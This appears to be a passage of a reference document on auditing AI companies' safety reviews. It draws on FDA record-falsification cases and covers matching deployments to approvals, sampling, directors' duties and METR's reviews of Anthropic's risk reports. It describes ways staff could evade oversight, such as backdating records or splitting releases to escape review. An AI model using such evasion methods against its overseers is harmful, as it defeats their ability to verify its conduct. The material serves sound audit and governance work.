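Several recent FDA warning letters describe staff who created, altered or threw away records. Most of these letters concern factories and their testing laboratories rather than clinical trials. A warning letter gives FDA's view, which the company may dispute.

At Tyche, a maker of active ingredients, operators admitted falsifying temperatures for a drying oven that nobody had switched on. The batch later failed a test for leftover solvents. Several people also helped make a "backdated calculation sheet" to show FDA's investigators, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. They included the quality control manager and an assistant manager in quality assurance, who should have caught false records. Safety staff at an AI company could also falsify a record if they were embarrassed about a review they forgot.

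Tyche removed some of the employees from this work, but FDA considered the response inadequate. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, FDA wanted to know what would stop the others from doing it again, and complained that the company had not interviewed current and former employees to find out how far the problem went.

In a letter covered by RAPS, FDA reported torn batch records on the roof at Unexo Life Sciences, which makes medicated skin patches. The FDA Group describes what appears to be the same letter and says FDA also reported incomplete duplicates with the same batch numbers and issue dates as records the company had already given the investigators. Someone who saw only one version might not have noticed a problem.

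*FDA Warning Letter* (2026) describes a 3 March letter to an Indian testing laboratory where an investigator found two garbage bags of torn test records. The letter also covers pre-signed and backdated data. The laboratory is probably Tentamus India. Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER* reports that FDA also objected to Tentamus staff keeping unofficial personal diaries.

At the French company Fareva Amboise, an investigator saw that employees could freely change the dates on computer systems. *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion* (2026) describes the warning letter that the FDA sent the company in April. This access doesn't prove that anyone changed a date, but the company would find it hard to rely on the system's timestamps if someone challenged a record.

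One FDA warning letter went to a manufacturer that had told investigators it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. According to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, the manufacturer also said the agent's output had never included the requirement to validate its manufacturing process. FDA still cited the manufacturer for inadequate controls. An AI company should likewise expect to be held responsible if an agent drafts its release file and leaves out a required test.

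### How much inspectors miss

According to *Good clinical practice for clinical trials* (2025), MHRA chooses which sponsors to inspect mostly based on risk. It also inspects sites after reports of serious breaches. Its 82 percent figure may therefore well be higher than the rate among all sponsors. But inspectors read only some of a company's files, so a company with no findings may still have defective ones.

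Enforcement figures are also an indirect measure of misconduct. FDA's warning letters about drugs rose 49 percent, from 167 in fiscal 2024 to 249 in fiscal 2025, while the number of drug inspections fell slightly, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Companies may have behaved worse, but FDA may also have chosen its targets better or become stricter.

The number of frauds that inspectors miss is unknown. Cetero's false records accumulated for years at a laboratory that FDA visited regularly, and Synapse had passed inspections by several authorities. Some organizations go a long time without a visit. One English hospital group had an inspection in March 2024 that was its first of that kind in ten years and produced two critical findings, according to Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *MHRA Regulatory Inspection* (2026).

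It is also unclear how much good records protect patients. EMA had no evidence that the medicines tested by GVK or Synapse had harmed anyone or failed to work, but routine monitoring of side effects may not be able to detect a generic that is slightly too weak or too strong. In at least one case, a false record did lead to a death. Seife describes a researcher who falsified laboratory results to hide a cancer patient's poor kidney and liver function. The first dose of the treatment killed the patient, and the researcher was sentenced to 71 months in prison.

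Few studies test whether sponsors with better files run safer trials. Such a study would be hard to interpret because a careful sponsor will probably both keep good files and look after its patients. The drug cases are therefore good evidence that records can expose a false claim, but much weaker evidence that keeping records makes a product safer. A board should have the same modest expectations of release files.

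### Lost, late, backfilled or fabricated

A gap or an odd date in a file can have very different causes. Regulators object to all of the defects below, but not equally:

| Defect | Drug case | Regulator's response | Example from M's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost record | A vendor shut down a system, and inspectors couldn't get its audit trail | MHRA included this in a critical finding, because inspectors could not verify the data | The filter's log existed, but a server deleted it |
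| Honest late entry | A Cetero supervisor wrote a memo in September 2009 to explain why staff had retested samples that April | FDA objected that the record was not contemporaneous, but listed this separately from the falsified records | Moreau, the filter engineer, files his proof on 25 June and marks it as late |
| Undisclosed backfilling | The quality unit at Chemspec, a drug ingredient maker, let operators complete batch records afterwards | FDA found the company's plan to reconcile missing records and review past ones inadequate | Moreau did check the filter on 1 June, but writes the report on 23 June and dates it 1 June |
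| Fabrication | Tyche's operators recorded temperatures for an oven that was off | FDA wanted a full investigation of how far the false data extended | Moreau never checked the filter, but files a report that he did |

The Chemspec case comes from Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER*, a summary of an inspection in 2025.

The supervisor at Cetero wrote the memo five months late, during an investigation into alleged improprieties. The memo had its true date on it, so no reader would have thought that staff wrote it in April, but FDA objected anyway. An honest late entry is still a defect, though a much smaller one than a false date.

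Without the filter's own log, a director can't tell whether Moreau backdated a report of a real check or invented the check. Even if the check was real, he lied about when he wrote the report, so she can no longer trust his other dates. FDA called Cetero's records falsified even though the technicians may well have prepared the samples at some other time.

The board's response should depend on the defect. If a record is lost, staff should try to rebuild the facts from other systems and disclose what they couldn't recover. An honest late entry normally needs only a reminder, unless the same team is always late. Undisclosed backfilling is a reason to check the author's other records, and fabrication is a reason to treat the release as unreviewed until someone has repeated the work.

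Staff will often dispute which one applies. The board can act without settling what Moreau intended, just as EMA could act without proving fraud at Synapse. If nobody can show that the filter was on, the company should stop new training jobs until somebody can.

### Warning signs and their AI counterparts

The cases contain several patterns that directors, or people working for them, could look for in AI records:

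| Warning sign | Drug case | AI counterpart | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent source disagrees | Cetero's door log | The results list a full test on 13 May, but the servers that run tests have no job from that day | The test ran on another group of servers |
| Records appear just before an inspection | Tyche's calculation sheet | Nine old releases acquire decision records in the week before a board meeting | Staff are catching up, and have marked the entries as late |
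| Impossible working hours | Cetero's technicians | One person scores 400 answers by hand in 20 minutes, or 3 seconds each | She scored them over two days and uploaded them together |
| Identical values | GVK's ECGs and Synapse's blood levels | Two test runs have the same response times to the millisecond | Someone filed the same run twice by mistake |
| Unofficial duplicates | Unexo's batch records and Tentamus's diaries | The test lead keeps a private spreadsheet with different scores | It contains early scores that she later corrected |
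| Unrecorded trial runs | Cetero's runs before the official ones | A "practice" folder contains tests that the results don't mention | Engineers were fixing the testing program |
| Signatures that come before the work | The laboratory with pre-signed data | A reviewer's approval is older than the analysis it approves | The analysis had a small correction after she signed |

The independent source is the most useful of these, provided that the people who did the work can't edit it. It helps if the company collects the data for some other purpose, because a forger may then forget that it exists. Cetero's door log, for example, was there to control entry to the building. Citeline's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data* describes another FDA case, in which data from a machine's control panel contradicted workers' batch records. An AI company has many such sources,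 including bills for computing time, login records, and calendar entries for meetings of the review body.

Sometimes the second source is in the same file. RAPS reports that the FDA wrote to a doctor whose case files contained measurements from patients' visits, although progress notes in the same files indicated that staff had not always taken them. At an AI company, a reviewer might write that "the jailbreak tests are still running" next to a final score dated before the comment.

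Corrections to records also need supporting evidence. MHRA's *GCP INSPECTION METRICS 1st APRIL 2015* (2017) describes a critical finding about electronic diaries in which patients recorded their doses and symptoms. Staff at trial sites had asked for changes to patients' entries, and the company had accepted them without adequate evidence.

Identical values are harder to interpret in AI records than in medical ones. Two people don't have the same blood levels hour after hour. But a model can give the same answer twice if engineers have switched off the randomness in how it chooses words, so identical answers to the same request may be genuine. Identical response times are more suspicious, because they vary with how busy the servers are.

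Any one of these signs will produce false alarms. Suppose a company has 200 release files and staff have secretly backfilled 4 of them. A sign that appears in 75 percent of backfilled files and 5 percent of honest ones would flag 3 backfilled files and about 10 honest ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged files would be backfilled. If the company flagged only files with two such signs, and the signs were independent, it would expect to flag about 2.25 backfilled files and 0.5 honest ones. Roughly four in five flagged files would then be backfilled, but the company would miss nearly half of the backfilled files. One sign is therefore a reason to ask for more records, but not enough evidence to accuse somebody.

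Language models also make some of the old signs of invented records less reliable. An employee inventing minutes for 20 meetings might once have copied the same paragraphs into all of them. With a model, he could quickly produce 20 different sets, each with its own plausible disagreement. He would still have to make them consistent with the calendar, the login records and the computing bill.

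## Testing the claims by matching releases to approvals

The warning signs from the drug cases help only when there is a file to read, and a release that skipped review, as the GPT-4 test in India reportedly did, has none. To find such a release, someone has to start with what the company's computers were serving to users and look for the matching approvals. Accountants call this comparison of two separately produced lists a reconciliation.

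### The procedure

The person who does the work, here called the checker, should:

1. Take the list of deployments from the serving systems, which run the models, and the access systems, which control who can use them.
2. Group the entries into releases, leaving no entry over.
3. Match each release to an approval or a signed exemption.
4. Check that the approval came before the first user got access.
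5. Compare the manifest that the reviewers approved with the manifest of what ran.
6. Check each condition against a source that the person responsible for it doesn't control.
7. Read a sample of the files in depth.

The review team can't supply the first list, because it knows only about the releases that somebody sent it. Even a list from the right system can have gaps. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the manual that US federal auditors use for information systems, tells them to verify that a list from management is complete, for example by checking the settings used to extract it. If an engineer searches for servers labeled "production", the results will leave out a server labeled "experiment", even if a thousand customers use it. The checker should therefore run the search herself or watch someone run it.

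For the fourth step, she needs the time of the first request from anyone outside the team that built the feature, which may be weeks before the announced launch. She should compare that time with the earliest proof that the approval existed, not with the date typed on it.

GAO accepts that an emergency change may go live before it is approved, if it goes through the usual review and testing shortly afterwards and someone periodically reads the logs to confirm this. If M's engineers strengthen a filter overnight to stop an attack, the checker should look for the tests that the company's rule requires within three working days, and record an exception only if they are missing or late.

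### What a list of product launches leaves out

A list of product launches is easy to get, but it omits most of the releases that people are likely to forget to review.

If a partner runs the model on its own servers, the developer's serving system has no record of the users. The checker then needs the record of model weights copied out of the company, the access keys the company has issued, and the partner's deployment log if the contract lets her see it. Developers often run limited tests through a separate system that turns a feature on for a small share of users, so she needs that system's history too.

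Staff use also belongs on the list. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that major internal deployments that a developer doesn't announce could add disproportionately to its risks. They cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

Internal use is hard to divide into releases because engineers can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems without ever reaching a launch date (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). One solution is to save the manifests of all internal systems on the first day of each month and compare them with the previous month's. Any change to a model, its tools or the group of staff who can use it then goes on the list.

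### Which way to trace

An auditor who suspects a business has left some sales out of its books won't find them by checking the recorded sales. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US audit regulator's standard on sampling, suggests starting from shipping documents, because goods that left the warehouse should appear there whether or not anyone recorded the sale. An AI company's equivalent is its deployment list, and tracing from deployments to approvals finds releases that skipped review.

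Tracing from approvals to evidence finds approvals that no evidence supports. Suppose the register contains an approval for giving M web search. The checker asks for the raw test results, the reviewers' comments and the calendar entry for the meeting. Even if none of these exists, a program that only matches deployments to approvals would pass the release.

Financial auditors need to test in both directions for the same reason. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, lists completeness (the books contain every transaction they should) and occurrence (the transactions in the books happened) as separate objectives.

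The checker should also check that no feature the review body rejected is running. When Toner learned that the DSB had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements, with a deployment list she could have checked whether users already had the other two.

### Eight releases by model M's company

In early July, a checker at M's company matches everything that went live between 1 April and 30 June.

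| Release | First access | Approval or exemption | Manifest | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Longer conversations, all customers | 7 April | Approved 2 April | Matches | None | Pass |
| 2. Web search, US customers | 28 April | Approved 24 April | Matches | Staff to read 200 sessions a week for eight weeks. They stopped after three | **Unmet condition** |
| 3. Voice calls, test with a partner bank | 12 May | None | No approved version to compare | None set | **No review** |
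| 4. Sending email for users, 500 customers | 19 May | Approved 21 May | Matches | None | **Approved after launch** |
| 5. Fine-tuning, at most 50 customers | 2 June | Approved 20 May | Matches | Met so far, but one proof arrived 24 days late | Late record |
| 6. Reworded system prompt | 4 June | Exemption signed 3 June | Matches | None | Pass |
| 7. M's successor, for 90 engineers on staff | 9 June | Approved 5 June | Matches | No access to training systems. Met | Pass |
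| 8. Larger file uploads, all customers | 23 June | Approved 18 June | Matches | None | Pass |

The register of decisions has entries for seven of the eight releases, all except the bank test. If the checker had started from the register, she would have listed only those seven and found a real decision for each. She found the bank test because the access system had issued the bank a key on 11 May. The company's public list of new features has only five of the eight releases and leaves out the bank test, the reworded prompt and the staff use.

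For fine-tuning, she compared the filter's log with the list of training jobs up to 30 June. The filter had screened every file, so the engineer's late entry was accurate and the company had met the condition.

The three exceptions need different responses. The company should turn off the voice calls until the reviewers have tested them. The email feature has since been approved, but someone should examine what it did in the two days before approval. For web search, staff can read a sample of the sessions from the five missed weeks, though it is too late to stop any harm the condition was meant to catch early.

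### How many releases to check

Eight releases are few enough to check by hand. A company that ships more often might have 200 in a year, and a busy checker may prefer a random sample.

Suppose 10 of the 200 lack approval and she picks 51. That leaves 149 releases outside the sample, so the first of the 10 has a 149 in 200 chance of being among them. If it is, the second has a 148 in 199 chance, and so on. The chance that she misses all 10 is:

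149/200 × 148/199 × … × 140/191 ≈ 0.049

She therefore has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. With a sample of 50, her chance would be just under 95 percent.

In a very large population with the same 5 percent rate, each pick has a 0.95 chance of being a release with approval, regardless of the earlier picks. She needs the smallest whole number n for which 0.95^n is no more than 0.05:

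n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That makes 59. In a similar example from the PCAOB, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed 5 percent.

If only one of 200 releases lacks approval, a random sample of n releases has an n in 200 chance of including it. A 95 percent chance requires checking 190 releases.

Vets face the same problem when they look for a few sick animals in a herd. A Slovenian government table for detecting disease contains all three figures (51, 59 and 190).

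Even the sample of 51 gives less protection than "95 percent" suggests. If 5 releases lacked approval instead of 10, she would miss all of them about 23 percent of the time. If 10 lacked approval, she would find only two or three on average, and the others would stay in use unless she then checked every release.

Auditors often use much smaller samples. For a control that a company performs weekly, GAO suggests testing 5 to 9 of the year's 52 instances. If one of 52 weekly releases had skipped review, a random sample of 9 would include it only about 17 percent of the time. GAO intends auditors to combine these samples with other evidence to judge whether a control generally works. A board also needs to know about a single release that skipped review, because that release may be the most dangerous one.

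Matching should cover every release. Once both lists use the same manifest hashes, a program can compare 200 deployments with 200 approvals as easily as 51 of each.

Reading a file in depth can take a day, so sampling makes sense here. If auditors can't justify the risk of leaving an item out of a sample, the PCAOB expects them to examine it individually. If 12 of the 200 releases are major, 60 moderate and 128 minor, the checker could read all 12 major files, plus 20 moderate and 10 minor ones chosen at random. She should make the random selection after the period has ended and without warning the teams, so that nobody can tidy the selected files.

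If 3 of the 60 moderate files have a serious defect, reading 20 gives her a 71 percent chance of including at least one. She would have to read 38 to reach 95 percent. The board can decide whether the extra 18 days of work are worth it.

Each group needs its own conclusion. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, allows auditors to project the results from one group only to that group. For example, twelve good files on major releases are not evidence that staff used exemptions properly for minor releases.

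These figures assume that she recognizes every defective file she reads. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US animal health agency APHIS, has a formula that allows for imperfect detection. If she recognized a defective file only 80 percent of the time, the sample needed to catch at least one of 10 defective files among 200 would rise from 51 to 64.

### What the directors should receive

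A manager could summarize the quarter like this:

> Every release in the second-quarter safety review register has a completed review. The safety team worked closely with product teams and is still improving its processes. We found no material issues.

The first sentence is true, but it would still be true if twenty releases had skipped review, because none of them would be in the register. The word "material" lets the manager leave out the email feature on the grounds that it turned out fine. The summary doesn't name any releases, so a director can't ask a useful follow-up question.

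A useful report also fits on one page:

> This report, prepared on 8 July, covers releases from 1 April to 30 June. We found 8 releases in the serving and access systems and matched all of them. Four met every requirement, one had a late record, and three had exceptions. The first exception is voice calls, which 312 of a partner bank's customers have used since 12 May without the review our policy requires before any outsider gets access. The partnerships team thought the rule did not cover demonstrations. We have no safety tests of the feature, and it is still running. The second is sending email. Customers got access on 19 May, two days before the approval our policy requires, because an engineer launched on the planned date without checking the register. Customers sent 3,900 emails in those two days, and nobody has examined them. The third is web search. Its approval required staff to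 read 200 sessions a week for eight weeks, but they stopped after three weeks, when the person responsible changed teams, and about 1,000 sessions remain unread. The late record was the proof that fine-tuning's data filter was on, which arrived 24 days late. The filter's log covers every training job. The review body also rejected one request, and that feature is not running. An outside account that we cannot identify sent 212 requests to M on 17 June. This may be a ninth release, and the head of security will report on it by 17 July. We read three files in depth (email, fine-tuning and staff use), but we did not judge whether the reviewers' decisions were right, and we could not inspect the bank's servers. We ask the board to decide whether voice calls should stop until the review is complete.

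GAO asks auditors to document four things about a failure: the rule, what happened, the cause and the effect. Reports often reduce the cause to "human error", but directors need to know the cause to choose a remedy. The remedy for the bank test is a clearer rule on demonstrations, while the early email launch requires a technical block that stops engineers from launching without an approval.

The example audit finding in Gomez and colleagues also includes management's response, an owner and a due date. The checker can add these once managers have replied, but she shouldn't delay the report for them while an unreviewed feature is running.

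The line on refusals gives directors some idea of whether the review process constrains releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which a company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a release. If the review body has approved 200 requests in a row without changing any, directors should ask whether the product teams are very careful or the reviewers feel unable to say no.

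The checker's statement of what she did not test keeps directors from reading too much into the counts. Gomez and colleagues recommend that, if she can't get the technical records at all, she offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects her conclusions.

### How the test can fail

The deployment list may be incomplete. The checker can estimate how much is missing by comparing the list with deployments found in other sources, such as support tickets, press reports and computing bills. If the list contains 18 of 20 such deployments, it may be missing about a tenth of all deployments. The estimate will be too low if secrecy keeps some test deployments out of both the list and the other sources.

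The matching program can also break. A company could run it every night, a form of what Gomez and colleagues call continuous auditing, but they warn that automated checks also need oversight. One simple test is to deploy a harmless dummy feature without an approval and see whether the program reports it the next morning.

**Staff may split a release to escape review.** Five small edits to a homework helper's system prompt could each pass the matching test with a signed exemption, but together turn the helper into a general assistant for children. To catch any splits the reviewers missed, the checker should compare each product's manifest at the end of the quarter with that of the last fully reviewed version. If the combined changes would have needed a review, she should report them as one unreviewed release.

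Laws offer limited help here. Kwon and Casper found that the EU's rules let the developer decide what counts as a "material" change to its safety justification, and that California and New York don't define which changes to an internal system require an updated disclosure between reporting periods.

**Managers may change the rule afterwards.** On 1 July, M's company could adopt a policy that exempts partner tests with fewer than 500 users. The bank test would then comply with the current policy, but it broke the one in force on 12 May. The checker should apply the version that was in force when the first user got access and list any later rule changes in her report. Even if the new rule is sensible, directors should know that managers adopted it seven weeks after a release it would have exempted.

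**Managers may dismiss exceptions as one-offs**, as the partnerships team might with the bank test. The FRC lets auditors treat a failure as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work gives them a "high degree of certainty" that it doesn't affect the other items. It also suggests that when several failures have something in common, auditors may examine every other item with that feature. A single partner test is enough reason for the checker to review every key the company has issued to a partner, including those from before April.

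The product lead for the email feature may say that the reviewers had already agreed by phone on 18 May. GAO doesn't accept such statements as sufficient evidence on their own. The report can mention a dated message from a reviewer that supports the claim, but if the company's policy requires a signed decision, the approval was still late. If a team says it lost the document recording an approval, both PCAOB and FRC would have auditors count the item as a failure unless other suitable evidence can replace it.

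Managers may also argue that another safeguard made the missing review harmless. For example, M's ordinary filters were supposed to be on during the bank test. Under GAO's manual, auditors need evidence that such a safeguard worked, and they still tell management about the original failure. The checker should likewise require evidence and still report the missing review to the board. If she confirms from the filter logs that the ordinary filters screened all the calls, she can add this to the entry on voice calls, but the number of exceptions stays at three.

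## Who should do the checking and what they need to see

The checker at M's company ended her report by asking the directors whether the bank's voice calls should stop. If they read the report and do nothing, they could face legal as well as safety problems. OpenAI's business arm, Anthropic and Alphabet are all incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors for ignoring such a report or for never arranging to get one.

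### What Delaware law expects of directors

Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a health-care company that pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors. In 1996 the Delaware judge William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need to oversee the company. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

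The plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just poor performance. That is so hard that for two decades judges dismissed nearly all of these suits early. More have survived since 2019.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received alarming test results well before the outbreak, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report such results. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because none of that showed that the directors themselves had tried to oversee food safety. By the same reasoning, an AI company's directors could face a similar suit if they have no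 system for learning about failed safety tests, even if they discuss every model launch.

*In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) is closer to the drug cases in this reference. Clovis was testing a lung cancer drug, and the trial's protocol counted a tumor's response only if a later scan confirmed it. Managers publicly reported a response rate of about 60 percent that included unconfirmed responses. The confirmed rate was roughly half that, and the shares lost most of their value in a day. This board did have a reporting system. The plaintiffs alleged that its reports showed the directors what managers were counting, and that the directors did nothing. The court refused to dismiss the claim.

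After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors too. In 2021 the court let the main claim go ahead. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and that managers told the directors about it only when the managers chose to. After the first crash, the directors accepted the chief executive's assurances that the plane was safe. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

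All three rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. So they show what a board can be sued for, and none is a finding that a director acted in bad faith.

### What is untested for AI companies

No Delaware court appears to have decided how the Caremark duty applies to an AI company's safety reviews. Plaintiffs would argue that safety is as central to a company like Anthropic as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. That argument seems plausible, but they would face several difficulties.

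The strongest claims against directors have involved laws the company had to obey. Courts are much more reluctant to blame directors for failing to foresee an ordinary business risk. Now that California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, skipping a review may break the law as well as company rules, which should make the plaintiffs' argument easier.

They would also need to show that the company suffered a loss, because shareholders bring these suits on its behalf. If M's voice feature had coached a few of the bank's customers into bad decisions and nobody had sued or fined anyone, M's company might have lost nothing, even though the customers were harmed. When a company is private, most of its shareholders are employees and investors who may not want to sue the people running it.

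In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers share directors' duty of oversight, within their own areas. An executive in charge of safety reviews who noticed that releases were going out without them would be taking a risk by not telling the board.

### Why minutes matter more since 2025

The shareholder in *Marchand* obtained Blue Bell's board minutes before suing. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's "books and records". If the formal minutes had little detail, judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails too.

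In March 2025 the legislature replaced that open phrase with a list that includes minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials given to directors in connection with their decisions. If a company has no minutes, the court can order the nearest equivalent. For most other records, a shareholder must now show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

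A shareholder of M's company could therefore probably get the minutes of the meeting, and the checker's one-page report if the directors acted on it. She would have much more trouble getting the release file with the 4–1 vote and the dissent, unless someone had sent it to the board.

This change gives a bad board some protection, because it is now harder to find out what happened when the minutes say only "the directors discussed safety". It also gives a careful board a good reason to write proper minutes, which may be the only evidence a judge sees. A useful entry would read: "The board read the report on second-quarter releases. It ordered voice calls to be switched off until the review is complete and asked the head of security to confirm this by 11 July."

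Under *Marchand*, directors can breach their duty by arranging not to know about problems. Some may still prefer not to get lists of exceptions, because each one is a warning they could later be accused of ignoring.

### Four possible checkers

Directors have a stronger right to records than shareholders do. Under Delaware law, a director can inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to her position. If managers refuse, she can go to court, where the company has to show that her purpose is improper. The legislature narrowed the meaning of "books and records" in 2025, and the clause on directors uses the same phrase, so a manager might argue that it doesn't cover test logs. A board can avoid that argument by writing its access to test logs into its own rules.

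A director with a right to read 200 release files still won't read them. Somebody has to do it for her.

| Checker | Independence | Expertise | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee with its own staff | High, if no executive sits on it | Whatever it hires | Strongest legal right inside the company | Days |
| Internal audit | Moderate. It reports to the board, but the company employs it | Good on controls, weaker on models | Broad and continuous | Days to weeks |
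| Outside auditor | Depends on who pays and who can end the contract | Can be the best of the four | Whatever the contract allows | Weeks to months |
| Regulator | Highest | Varies | Can compel answers, once it knows what to ask | Often months |

One employee working for the board, with a login to the DSB's records, could have answered Toner's question about the three GPT-4 enhancements in an afternoon. Internal audit is a better choice for matching every deployment to an approval every quarter, because that work is repetitive and needs someone who knows the company's systems.

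Gomez and colleagues compare three levels at which internal auditors could work. Audits of a model's behavior cost the most, cause the most friction with launches and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance, such as who may approve a release and whether they did, cost the least and stay valid longest. An auditor who has never trained a model can answer a governance question, such as whether five people voted on fine-tuning on 20 May, but it takes specialists to judge whether 400 requests were a good test of the data filter. A company can cover both kinds of question by employing a head of audit who brings in outside experts for the technical work, which Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing.

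By one estimate, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year would find about three new models already in use. Some also question whether internal audit can stay independent in fast-moving companies that their founders still lead. The board committee, not the chief executive, should therefore hire the head of audit, set her pay and decide whether to dismiss her.

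Under Commitment 8, companies that signed the EU code must already make someone responsible for giving the board, or an equivalent body, assurance about how the company manages systemic risk. They can choose who does the work. A company could satisfy the commitment with a sub-committee and a thin annual memo, so directors shouldn't assume that signing the code has given them an audit function.

Regulators are the most independent checkers, but they are poorly placed to be a board's first check. They usually learn about a release from the company, and they work for the public. The AI Office has no duty to tell M's directors what it finds.

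### What an outside auditor can promise

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss reviews in which an outsider assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. They expect these reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn that the reviews could create security risks, add costs and damage the company's reputation, but they think practices from other industries can partly reduce these problems. The paper sets out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so a company can start small.

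Such a review is a good way to check the claim that a release "passed", but it is only as demanding as the framework. OpenAI's framework allows its leadership to decide on a release without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. If a reviewer found that this had happened ten times in a year, they would have to report that OpenAI had complied. The directors would still want to know about those decisions, so they should ask the reviewer to count them.

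In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose wider audits, in which auditors would use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against outside standards. They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. The examples in the last column are illustrations for M's company.

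| Level | Reliance on the company's word | What an auditor might do about M |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy. The auditor mostly assesses a particular system with information the company provides | Test the copy of M that the company supplies, and accept that customers get the same one |
| AAL-2 | Less. The auditor sees more non-public information and looks at risks across the company | Read the decisions, interview reviewers and match approvals to deployments |
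| AAL-3 | Less again. The auditor takes few assumptions for granted | Take the deployment list directly from the serving systems, and test whether any servers are missing from it |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out material deception | Show that no hidden server runs an unreviewed copy |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, recommend it as a baseline, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so a board can't currently buy an audit that would rule out determined deception by managers. The board should ask any auditor which level their conclusion reaches, because "independently audited" could mean only AAL-1.

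They also want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold, since a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days. They would give boards the full, unredacted report even if the public gets only a summary.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks, and the terms of those reviews have changed considerably. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size,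 its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither.

METR had much deeper access for the two reviews it published on 5 November. They concern a claim that directors would find hard to check themselves. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A doubling is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy.

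Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

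METR also read the private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

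In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR also suggested it would have been more informative to describe the acceleration as roughly two than as below two. Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it didn't tell readers that the company considered it plausible that it had crossed the threshold.

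For October, most of the METR team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

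The public can check only part of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of what it saw but couldn't describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of forecasts.

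Anthropic also controlled some of what METR could look into. It could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected, according to Brinsa. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny doesn't give a reason. There may have been a good one, but a company with the power to cancel a check could use it to avoid an unfavorable conclusion.

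METR disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

### What the reviews show about access and publication

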